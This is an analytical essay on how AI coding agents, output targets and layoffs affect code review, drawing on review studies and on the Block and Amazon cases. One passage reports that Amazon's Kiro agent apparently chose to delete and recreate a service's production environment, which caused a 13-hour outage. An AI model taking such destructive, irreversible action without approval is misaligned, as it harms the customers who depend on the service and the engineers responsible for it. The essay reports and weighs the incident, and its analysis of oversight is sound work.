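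Faros counts review by either a person or an AI system as "any review", so human review may have fallen further than this figure suggests. AI systems reviewed 25% of pull requests in the 2026 sample, up from none in the earlier one. Suppose people used to review 90 of every 100 pull requests and nobody reviewed the other 10. If 13 now get no review and 25 get an AI review, people may be reviewing as many as 87, if they also review all of those 25, or as few as 62, if they review none of them.

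AI use generally grew over the two years, so a team's high-use quarters tend to be its most recent ones, and Faros could mistake the effect of another recent change, such as a hiring freeze, for an effect of AI. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so the report would omit a measure of review that stayed the same.

Many of these teams probably faced pressure to use AI. Faros found that the share of developers with a licence had stayed flat while use rose, and attributed this to companies "actively driving adoption" among people who weren't using their licences. But it didn't compare teams with and without targets, so its figures can't show what effect the targets had.

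LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report '26* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. It separates changes an agent wrote and submitted from those a developer made with or without AI help. The table gives 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of the pull requests in each group were at or below the figure.

| Type of pull request | Lines changed | Wait until a review starts | Review time, up to the merge |
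|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 157 | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |
| With AI help | 408 | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Submitted by an agent | 293 | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |

Pull requests submitted by agents wait about 5.3 times as long for a reviewer as those written without AI. Pearson blames this on overloaded reviewers, but a shortage of reviewers should delay everyone's changes. Unless agents are mostly used on teams that were already slow, reviewers seem to be leaving agents' work until last. LinearB suggests that they hesitate because the changes are larger and nobody clearly owns them.

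Reviewers may still be careful with pull requests that have waited a long time. LinearB's *Engineering benchmarks and research* reports that 32.7% of AI pull requests merge within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. Some of the AI pull requests that don't merge in that time may be abandoned experiments, but reviewers are doing part of their job when they leave doubtful changes unmerged.

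AI-assisted changes are much larger than changes written without AI, yet their review time is 23% shorter. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning them for major problems instead of reading them in depth. The changes could also be easier to review, since LinearB found that developers use AI more for new code than for reworking old code.

### Why review can take longer and be less careful

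Suppose a colleague picks up the discount-code change an hour after its author submits it, reads it for 20 minutes, and approves it. A year later, a similar change waits two days and gets four minutes of reading. Because the elapsed time has risen from 80 minutes to more than 48 hours, someone who looked only at that figure might think reviewers had become more thorough, even though they spent a fifth as long reading.

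Review time measured from the moment a reviewer starts still includes waiting, because the reviewer may comment on Monday and get an answer on Wednesday. Faros takes its review times from teams' task-tracking systems, where a task can stay "in review" all weekend while nobody looks at the code.

Total working hours are also a poor measure of how much attention reviewers give to code. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports on a 2026 survey by Harness, another company that sells tools to software teams. About 81% of developers said they spend more time on code review than they did before AI tools, and 28% said they spend 30% longer on it. ITPro doesn't give the number of respondents, and the answers depend on developers' memories of how they worked before.

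Even if the answers are accurate, each change may be getting less attention. Suppose a developer used to review 10 changes in five hours, or 30 minutes each, and now reviews 20 in six and a half hours, or 19.5 minutes each. The developer can truthfully report spending 30% more time on review, although each change gets about a third less. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

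### Agent-written changes in open source

Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and retrieved the histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

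A minority of projects probably account for most of this improvement. The typical project merged almost no agent-written changes without review in any month. But among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

The projects that skipped some reviews seem to have chosen which ones to skip. They merged 69% of agent-written test changes without human review, but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. This is sensible if a faulty test does less harm than a faulty fix, though a faulty test can hide a bug.

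*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports bleaker results. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only 15.9% had any visible human involvement. The data come from AIDev, a public collection, and mostly cover the first seven months of 2025, so they largely predate the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found. The study also counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone silently approved it.

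The choice of projects also makes a large difference. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects for which they had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the share of agent-written ones without a review dropped to 28.9%. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

Instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written changes and 1.6% of those on human-written ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less. A reviewer who tells an agent to stop removing the space from "BLACK FRIDAY" has read the code carefully, but the researchers' automatic sorting would probably count that comment as an instruction, whereas it would count "thanks" as ordinary human review.

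### Is the developer who invoked the agent a reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in reviewing each merged pull request. They averaged the shares from each project, so small projects count as much as large ones. The figures cover the whole period, including the early months when many agent-written changes had no review.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
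|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, only the bottom two rows are independent review. The independently reviewed share is then 25.4% for agent-written changes and 48.0% for human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the agent-written share rises to 65.5%. The human-written share doesn't change.

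Both ways of counting are defensible, but they suit different questions. A developer who reads the agent's code is a second reader and may catch the agent's mistakes, but is much less likely to notice a mistake in their own request. If they forgot, when asking for the fix, that some discount codes contain spaces, they may well forget it again when checking the result. Their review also doesn't teach anyone else how the code works.

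Agarwal and colleagues count a change as reviewed even if the only person involved was the developer who invoked the agent, which also affects the improvement since mid-2025. They found that independent review grew only modestly and that most of the improvement came from more changes getting some review. Part of it could therefore be developers leaving a written record of checks on their own agents' work.

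### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests in open-source projects between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's reviewing to 36.8% in the later part. Most of the other reviews were comments without a decision, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code.

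The researchers also sorted each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier period to 13.5 hours in their later one. As in the discount-code example, changes waited longer but got less attention.

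Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. They found later pull requests were no smaller, so easier changes probably don't explain the rise in approvals. General leniency doesn't seem to explain it either, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

However, better code could explain much of the result. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that the drop in comments points to less inspection, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. But careful reviewers would also find less to comment on in better code, so the drop is only weak evidence of carelessness.

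*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, found that approval rates rose first and that each reviewer's writing style then changed in its own way, with no uniform deterioration. Because it uses the same reviews, it can't independently confirm the rise in approvals.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more work into AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers read the code more closely, or only that it needed more repairs.

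The results from Agarwal and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the opposite of Yu's. One study measures how many changes get a review, and the other how the same people review over time. The share of a project's agent-written changes that get reviewed could rise from half to nearly all while its busiest reviewers spend less effort on each. The periods of agent activity covered by the two studies also overlap by only about three months.

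### What open source can tell us about targets

Most open-source projects have no employer's target for merged changes. The people who maintain them can usually leave a doubtful pull request open without hurting their own performance reviews. Review coverage has grown in open source, which suggests that agent-written code doesn't inevitably lead people to stop reviewing. If the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe is real, it suggests that people can become less careful even without such a target.

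It would be a mistake to treat open source as a control group for companies, for several reasons:

- Maintainers often receive code from strangers, which gives them a reason for suspicion that colleagues at a company may lack.
- He and colleagues measured review of all pull requests at their company. Agarwal and colleagues' improvement concerns only merged changes that they could link to an agent.
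- Coverage at the company started high, while fewer than half of agent-written changes in open source had a human review in mid-2025. Open-source projects had much more room to improve.
- Companies pay some people to work on open-source projects, so some of these contributors may have targets too.

Open-source projects have also responded with their own rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research on policies that generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and keep a person involved and accountable. Projects that adopted such policies had more extensive review discussions. The policies may have caused this, or projects that already cared about review may have been more likely to adopt them.

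### Pressure in Agarwal and colleagues' theory

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of how agents affect review because the results in their GitHub data were unstable. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review and used AI models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then identified 26 factors and 67 links between them from these claims, largely by hand.

The theory includes pressure on reviewers, but the researchers don't describe an employer's target as a cause. They define the outside drivers as properties of agent-written code, and name its volume and speed, its polished appearance, the lack of a known reason behind it, and the risks it poses to data and intellectual property. That definition excludes a manager's target, and no target or deadline appears in the theory's 17 numbered claims.

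Reviewers come under pressure when the number of changes waiting for review grows but the time for review doesn't. They look at each change less deeply, and they may also lose the motivation to do the job well, which makes their reviews shallower still. One practitioner wrote that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-generated pull requests in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading".

The theory does not mention targets, but that is weak evidence that they don't matter. The theory is based on what people chose to write in public, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test.

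They also argue that reviewers' expertise and the way a team organises its work, rather than the technology, determine whether agents make review better or worse. That may be true of a volunteer project that can let changes wait, but a company team that has to double its merged changes within a year has less freedom to slow down.

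## What do staffing cuts do to the time available for review?

Some companies have cut staff on the grounds that AI lets the remaining people produce as much as before, or more. If they are right, fewer people have to review at least the same amount of code.

### Block's cut of 4,000 jobs

In February 2026 Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote to shareholders that "a significantly smaller team" using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better" (Maruf, 2026, *Block lays off nearly half its staff because of AI*). He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year.

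In an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, chief financial officer Amrita Ahuja said that nobody set a percentage for the cuts from the top. She said leaders across the company planned them around three principles, including keeping Block's platforms resilient and trustworthy. She also acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term.

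The 4,000 jobs include all kinds of staff, and it is unclear how many were engineers. TBPN Digest (2026) cites an employee's post claiming that Block had cut close to 70% of its engineers. Nobody has confirmed that figure, which may apply only to particular teams.

Teams also became much smaller. a16z's *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026), an interview with Block executive Owen Jennings, describes teams of three doing what teams of 14 used to do. Chiang's *Coexisting with AI* gives a second-hand account of squads of one to six people who can switch quickly between products. On a team of three, an author has two colleagues who could review a change, down from 13 on a team of 14. An engineer working alone has to find a reviewer elsewhere, who may not know the code.

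In June, Block (2026) announced Builderbot, a system that coordinates several coding agents and takes requests through the company's chat. It merges about 1,500 pull requests a week, roughly 15% of Block's production code changes, which implies a total of about 10,000 a week. An engineer can use it to change a service they have never worked on, which makes the change harder for them to check because they may not know what else the service has to do. Block did not state how many of Builderbot's pull requests a person reviews.

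AI systems do some of the checking at Block. *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence* describes the company's AI reviewers as "guardians" that do more than raise options and wait for a person to act. They might catch many of the faults that a busier workforce would miss, but outsiders can't judge this unless Block publishes defect or review figures. Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that by August Dorsey was telling investors that the company develops and ships products faster than before. Either better tools or less checking could explain the faster shipping.

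### Was AI the reason for the cut?

Block grew from 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 by late 2023. Dorsey admitted that the company had over-hired during the pandemic and had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, a problem it corrected only in 2024. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* reports that Block had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, and argues that Dorsey was at least partly "AI-washing", or using AI to justify cuts that had other causes.

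Block's earlier cuts also support this view. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before Block announced that it was cutting nearly half its staff, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a much smaller reduction.

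Dorsey replied that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had also expanded into lending and banking. Ahuja told critics to "look at the data". Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the company grew, then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

The 2026 figure is poor evidence of AI's effect. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% and planned to keep about 60% of its staff. If the forecast came true, gross profit per employee would almost double (1.18 / 0.6 ≈ 1.97), whether the reason was AI, new customers or cutting staff the company had never needed. The earlier rise is better evidence that Block could grow with fewer people, but a company that had hired too many could do that too.

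Ahuja's most direct evidence is a risk-assessment model that used to take a full quarter to build and took a fraction of that time with AI tools. Estrada also reports a 40% increase per engineer since September, but it is unclear from the wording whether output or use of the tools increased. These gains could help explain why Block cut so many jobs at once, after smaller rounds in 2024 and 2025. Over-hiring is probably a big part of why it had so many jobs to cut.

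Other companies have made weaker claims. Armstrong named AI as one influence on Coinbase's cut in May. Maruf describes recent cuts at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Verizon as only "tangentially related to AI", and notes that Meta's headcount had nearly doubled in about two years. Executives have an incentive to mention AI, since investors may prefer a company that is ahead of its rivals to one that is correcting a mistake. Block's shares rose by up to 24% after the announcement, though they might have risen on the savings alone.

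Block's explanation later became less definite. *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, in which the entertainment site Baller Alert summarizes Business Insider's reporting, describes further cuts in November 2026. In its notice to staff, Block mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI. The notice named operations teams rather than engineering, and Block did not disclose how many people lost their jobs.

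The dispute matters for code review because the two explanations imply different workloads. If Block had too many engineers, some of those who left may have been writing little code that needed review. If AI made up for their work, their share of the code is still produced every week, and other people have to take over the reviewing they did. This second explanation is therefore more worrying for review, although it sounds better to investors.

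### When ten engineers become seven

In this invented example, ten engineers each open 4 changes a week and have time to review 6 carefully. Every change needs one reviewer. The team opens 40 changes a week and has time to review 60.

Three engineers leave, and AI doubles the output of the seven who remain. They now open 56 changes a week but can carefully review only 42. If they keep reading carefully, the queue grows by 14 a week. Otherwise they have to read some changes quickly or leave them to an AI reviewer.

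The departures look like the cause, but if all ten had stayed and doubled their output, they would have opened 80 changes and had time for 60. That is the same 75%. When everyone writes and reviews the same amount, the number of engineers cancels out:

$$\text{share reviewed carefully} = \frac{\text{reviews each engineer has time for}}{\text{changes each engineer opens}} = \frac{6}{8}$$

This team can therefore keep up with review if output per person rises by up to 50%, with or without a layoff. The 46% gain that He and colleagues attribute to AI is just within that limit, but the full rise at their company, to 2.09 times the old level, exceeds it.

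A staffing cut alone causes a shortage of review time when some of the code comes from sources other than the people who leave. The table shows this case and others.

| After three of the ten engineers leave | Changes that need a human reviewer | Careful reviews available | Share reviewed carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each engineer still opens 4 changes | 28 | 42 | 100% |
| The seven together produce the old total of 40 | 40 | 42 | 100% |
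| Output per engineer doubles | 56 | 42 | 75% |
| Output doubles, and extra duties leave each engineer time for only 5 reviews | 56 | 35 | 63% |
| Output doubles, and an AI reviewer safely handles 14 changes | 42 | 42 | 100% |
| Each engineer still opens 4 changes, and other staff open 20 with agents | 48 | 42 | 88% |

In the last row, the original ten engineers had just enough time to review all 60 changes, 40 of their own and 20 from other staff. The cut removes the capacity for 18 reviews but only 12 changes. Block may be in a similar position, since Chiang reports that its designers and product managers now also open pull requests.

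A cut does no harm to review in three of these six cases. The simplest is the second, in which the company uses AI to lower costs and doesn't ask for more output. But Dorsey promised that a smaller team would "do more", and a company with a target for merged changes may find it hard to keep output at the old level.

Automated review can also close the gap if it is reliable on enough of the changes. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks*, a software company's account of its own review queue, describes an experiment with automatically approving changes that affect only tests. The experiment worked, but only a handful of changes a week qualified, so it barely reduced the load. The company then built a more ambitious review system. The changes that are safest to automate may be too few, or too quick to read, to free much of reviewers' time.

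Managers planning a cut can easily overlook the fourth row. The engineers who leave also used to answer customers' technical questions, take turns on call at night and look after old systems. Someone has to take over those duties, and review is one of the few parts of the week that people can shorten without anyone noticing at first.

### Why losing experienced reviewers matters more

The example assumes that everyone can review the same number of changes. Suppose instead that four senior engineers can each review 9 changes a week and six junior ones can each review 4. The team's total is still 60. If three juniors leave, the team can review 48 changes, or 86% of the 56, but only 33, or 59%, if three seniors leave instead.

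Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents have removed that advantage, so a team depends more on what its reviewers already know.

That knowledge is often specific to one product, and extra review time can't fully replace it. A reviewer who helped set up the "BLACK FRIDAY" code can see within a minute that the agent's fix will break it. If that person has left, a remaining colleague could spend an hour on the same line and still miss the problem, because nothing in the change mentions the older code.

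A company that uses throughput to choose whom to dismiss could lose the engineers who do the most review. By that measure, an engineer who reviews nine changes a week and merges two looks less productive than one who reviews none and merges six. *At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) describes supervising AI-written code as work that is essential to quality and security but that companies often don't measure.

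Adding reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem either, since human review coverage fell at the company that He and colleagues studied even as the number of reviewers grew.

### Does AI move work onto experienced developers?

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, examined how the first version of GitHub Copilot affected open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The preview that GitHub released in June 2021 officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the release to a year after. They studied 2,755 projects and, in a separate analysis of individuals, 1,699 contributors.

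Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% in lines of code added and 4.3% in pull requests, relative to the others. Their pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework, measured by the commits people added after first submitting them. The researchers treat this rework as a sign of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. It could also mean that reviewers asked for more improvements.

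The gains went to less experienced contributors. Xu and colleagues ranked contributors by how many commits they had made before Copilot, and called the top quarter "core". The table shows the estimated changes for the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Activity | Least active quarter | Core contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests reviewed | No clear change | +6.5% |
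| Projects in which they reviewed | No clear change | +5.4% |

The 6.5% rise in reviews is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.086), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. The evidence that core contributors reviewed across more projects is stronger (p = 0.006). This could matter because a reviewer who covers more projects probably knows each of them less well.

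Xu and colleagues conclude that review took experienced people away from writing code. They estimate that Copilot added about 10 pull requests a year to the roughly 166 that a core contributor already reviewed. But that increase seems too small to explain a 19% drop in commits, unless each review also took much longer.

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the core group, because people tend to return to their usual level of activity after an unusually busy or quiet year. Comparing core contributors with equally active people in the other languages would remove this effect, but the published formulas don't include a separate before-and-after change for core contributors in the comparison group.

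The study's data end in July 2022, when Copilot suggested lines as a person typed and could not open a pull request by itself. The researchers could not see who used Copilot. Their results make it plausible that AI increases the work of experienced reviewers, but they are weak evidence of how large the increase is with today's agents.

Xu and colleagues warn of "a shrinking pool of experts", but neither they nor He and colleagues studied layoffs. To measure the effect of a cut, researchers would need a company's review records from before and after it, with reviewers sorted by experience. Comparing them with records from a similar company that adopted the same tools but kept its staff would make the evidence much stronger. Without such evidence, the claim that AI-justified layoffs reduce checking rests on arithmetic and what is known about workload.

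### Fewer junior hires now, fewer reviewers later

Guizani and colleagues claim that companies adopting AI have begun to expect more output while cutting headcount and entry-level roles. Their position paper has no new hiring data, so it can't show how large the decline is or whether AI caused it. Companies could also be hiring fewer beginners because they overhired during the pandemic, as Block did.

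A pause in junior hiring may at first give reviewers more time, because beginners need a lot of help and their code takes longer to check. A manager who stops hiring them could see faster reviews within a few months and conclude that the decision worked.

A team that stops hiring junior engineers runs short of experienced reviewers years later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team hires one junior a year, that each takes five years to become able to review its most difficult changes, and that one experienced reviewer leaves every year. If the team hires nobody from 2026 to 2028, it still has as many experienced reviewers until 2031, because juniors hired earlier replace those who leave. By the end of 2033 it is three short. Juniors hired in 2031 would not be able to review the most difficult changes until 2036.

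A company can fill the gap by recruiting experienced people from other companies, but there will be fewer of them if many companies cut junior hiring in the same years. A rule like Shopify's, which requires teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire, could reduce junior hiring further, because an agent may already do first-year work as well as a beginner.

Training can suffer even where juniors still get hired. Guizani and colleagues note that junior developers learn by asking questions and by reviewing code with experienced colleagues, and they worry that AI will replace some of these conversations. A junior who has spent five years passing agents' code along may not have learned what a good reviewer needs to know. But an agent that explains unfamiliar code could help juniors learn this in less than five years, and by 2033 better AI reviewers might reduce the number of experienced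 people a team needs. A company that stops training reviewers now is betting on those improvements, and it would need years to reverse the decision if they don't arrive.

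## Have these policies led to outages or hidden defects?

Between early 2025 and early 2026, some Amazon engineers reported output goals and growing pressure to use AI, and the company cut about 30,000 jobs. In the same period it had several outages, at least two of which involved AI tools. The published evidence doesn't establish that the pressure caused the outages, though the timing suggests it. Most of this evidence comes from leaked documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

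### Output goals and AI targets at Amazon

Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* quotes a New York Times report from May 2025 in which three Amazon engineers said that managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI. Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports that using AI was technically optional, but that engineers said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews. Jacobs also describes teams that had shrunk from a dozen developers to half that number and still had to deliver as much code. If the ten-person team in the earlier invented example were cut to five engineers and still produced 40 changes a week, they would have time to review only 30 carefully.

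In a passage quoted by jsr6720 in *John Henry and the Steam Engine*, one engineer said that features that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. He said he managed this by using AI and holding fewer meetings to get colleagues' feedback and explore other ideas. Fewer meetings meant less scrutiny, but such meetings are different from code review, which he may not have reduced.

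In a November 2025 memo, Amazon recommended Kiro, its own AI coding tool, to its engineers and ruled out support for additional outside tools. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's shops, was one of the two executives who signed it. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A developer can meet that target by asking an AI tool one question a week, so the target by itself gives little reason to skip a review. The output goals are more likely to lead developers to skip reviews.

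Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon dismissed corporate workers in two main rounds, about 14,000 in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and 16,000 more in January. Chief executive Andy Jassy had predicted in June that AI would let Amazon employ fewer people, but he attributed the October cuts to culture and to overly fast growth during the pandemic. These totals don't show how many code reviewers Amazon lost.

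### The 13-hour interruption in December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, has a tool called Cost Explorer that helps customers track their spending. In mid-December it was down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The Stack reports that a senior employee said engineers had let the agent act "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

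Amazon replied in February that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect core services such as computing and storage, and prompted no customer inquiries. The company called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", though a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The Decoder (2026) reports that Amazon also considered it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and pointed out that Kiro requests permission before it acts unless users change that setting.

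The two accounts of the December incident can both be true. The access settings allowed the deletion and, if the four people are right, Kiro decided to carry it out. An engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, but might have looked for a less drastic repair first. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) holds engineers responsible for setting limits on their agents, but adds that agents can fail in ways developers don't expect until they experience the failure themselves.

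In response, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. Peer review was therefore probably not compulsory for such access before. This is consistent with TechRadar's report that, according to the newspaper's sources, the agent's output had not received the approval that a person's work usually would.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On Thursday, March 5, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for about six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

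The March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider's report on internal documents. Someone had released a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. Three days earlier, customers had seen wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, had contributed to that incident.

These were among four high-severity incidents in one week. A cluster like this can occur by chance. A company that averages one serious incident a week will have a week with four or more about once a year, if the incidents are independent. Amazon's usual rate isn't public. A longer trend would be better evidence, and a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on March 10 described one.

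According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread effects, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon may have concluded that the claim was wrong or found it embarrassing.

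Amazon published a rebuttal that makes these points:

- The meeting was a routine weekly review, and the outages it discussed were separate and unrelated.
- Only one incident involved AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
- The cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Amazon's systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.
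- None of the incidents involved AI-written code, and none involved AWS.
- Amazon did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.
- It fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

This rebuttal covers outages from a single week, while the deleted reference concerned incidents over several months. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes caused incidents in the autumn. The two phrases also differ in meaning, since an engineer who changes a setting on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code.

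Amazon's claim that the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. Amazon may mean that better safeguards would have contained the error, and that the engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page directly.

### Did Amazon require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes?

The Financial Times reported that, according to Treadwell's note, junior and mid-level engineers "require more senior engineers to sign off" changes they make with AI. Ars Technica (2026) published a version with the wording "will now require", which makes the rule sound new. Amazon called reports of new requirements false and told Rogelberg that these engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

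Business Insider's documents describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two people to review any code change to these systems, and to record it in an internal approval tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports the reset and Amazon's objection to blaming AI-written code.

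Amazon could have imposed the reset and still truthfully denied the sign-off requirement, because the reset would have covered every change to certain systems, not just those made by people who use AI. If the documents are accurate, its managers responded to the outages by requiring more human review, at least temporarily.

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that requiring a senior sign-off adds to the workload of a greatly reduced team. Requiring two reviewers per change would also add work, unless engineers made fewer changes during the reset.

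### Which links in the chain are documented?

These policies caused an outage through weaker checking only if four things are true of the same incident: managers pressed for speed or AI use, someone skipped or rushed a check because of that pressure, faulty AI work caused the failure, and a proper check would have caught the fault.

| Link | Cost Explorer, December | Delivery times, March 2 | Site outage, March 5 |
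|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from managers | Reported at the company, not for this team | Reported at the company, not for this team | Reported at the company, not for this team |
| Missing check | Reported by unnamed employees, and consistent with Amazon's remedy | Unknown | Yes, according to internal documents |
| Faulty AI work | An agent's action, though Amazon blames access settings | Probably wrong advice from an AI tool, not AI-written code | None, according to Amazon |
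| A check would have caught it | Likely | Depends on the reviewer | Unknown |

The March 2 column assumes that this was the one incident in which Amazon acknowledges AI involvement.

No column has all four links. The March 5 outage has the clearest evidence of a missing check, but Amazon denies that AI played any part in it. The person who bypassed the approval process may have faced a deadline or just found the process easy to avoid. In December, an agent probably acted without a second person's approval, but it was changing a running system, not submitting a pull request.

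Review would probably have helped in December, because a plan to delete a customer service's environment is hard to overlook. The error from the outdated wiki is more like the "BLACK FRIDAY" code, since catching it depended on what the reviewer knew. A reviewer who relied on the same page would have approved the error, but one who knew that the page was old could have spotted it at once.

Evidence about everyday checking at Amazon is also mixed. Jacobs reports that nearly 80% of "AI-generated code reviews", apparently code changes that AI had prepared for review, shipped without further edits. The changes may have been good, or nobody may have read them closely. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, describes an Amazon developer who feels that the company expects her to use the AI tool Kiro but still checks its work. She spends most of her time fixing what AI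 breaks, and sometimes discards all of Kiro's changes and starts again.

Several engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the job cuts, their units had to deal each day with more "Sev2" incidents, which need a fast response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. A unit could see more incidents without any system becoming less reliable, if it had taken over systems from teams that no longer exist.

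Amazon could answer much of this question from its internal incident reviews, called Correction of Error, which may show who wrote and who approved each change. These records would be even more useful if they included the team's deadline.

### What has happened at Amazon since March

The pressure to use AI continued after the outages. Fortune reported in May that one employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Some staff inflated their token counts with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. 404 Media spoke to an employee who cheated on Amazon's AI leaderboard after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because the leaderboard had met its goal of encouraging AI use.

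Amazon also stopped insisting on Kiro and let employees use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, as Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

Terkowitz warns in his memo that usage and throughput metrics could raise costs and make software more complex if managers treat them as targets. But he still allows staff to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. An engineer who hopes for promotion may therefore still want to score highly on these metrics.

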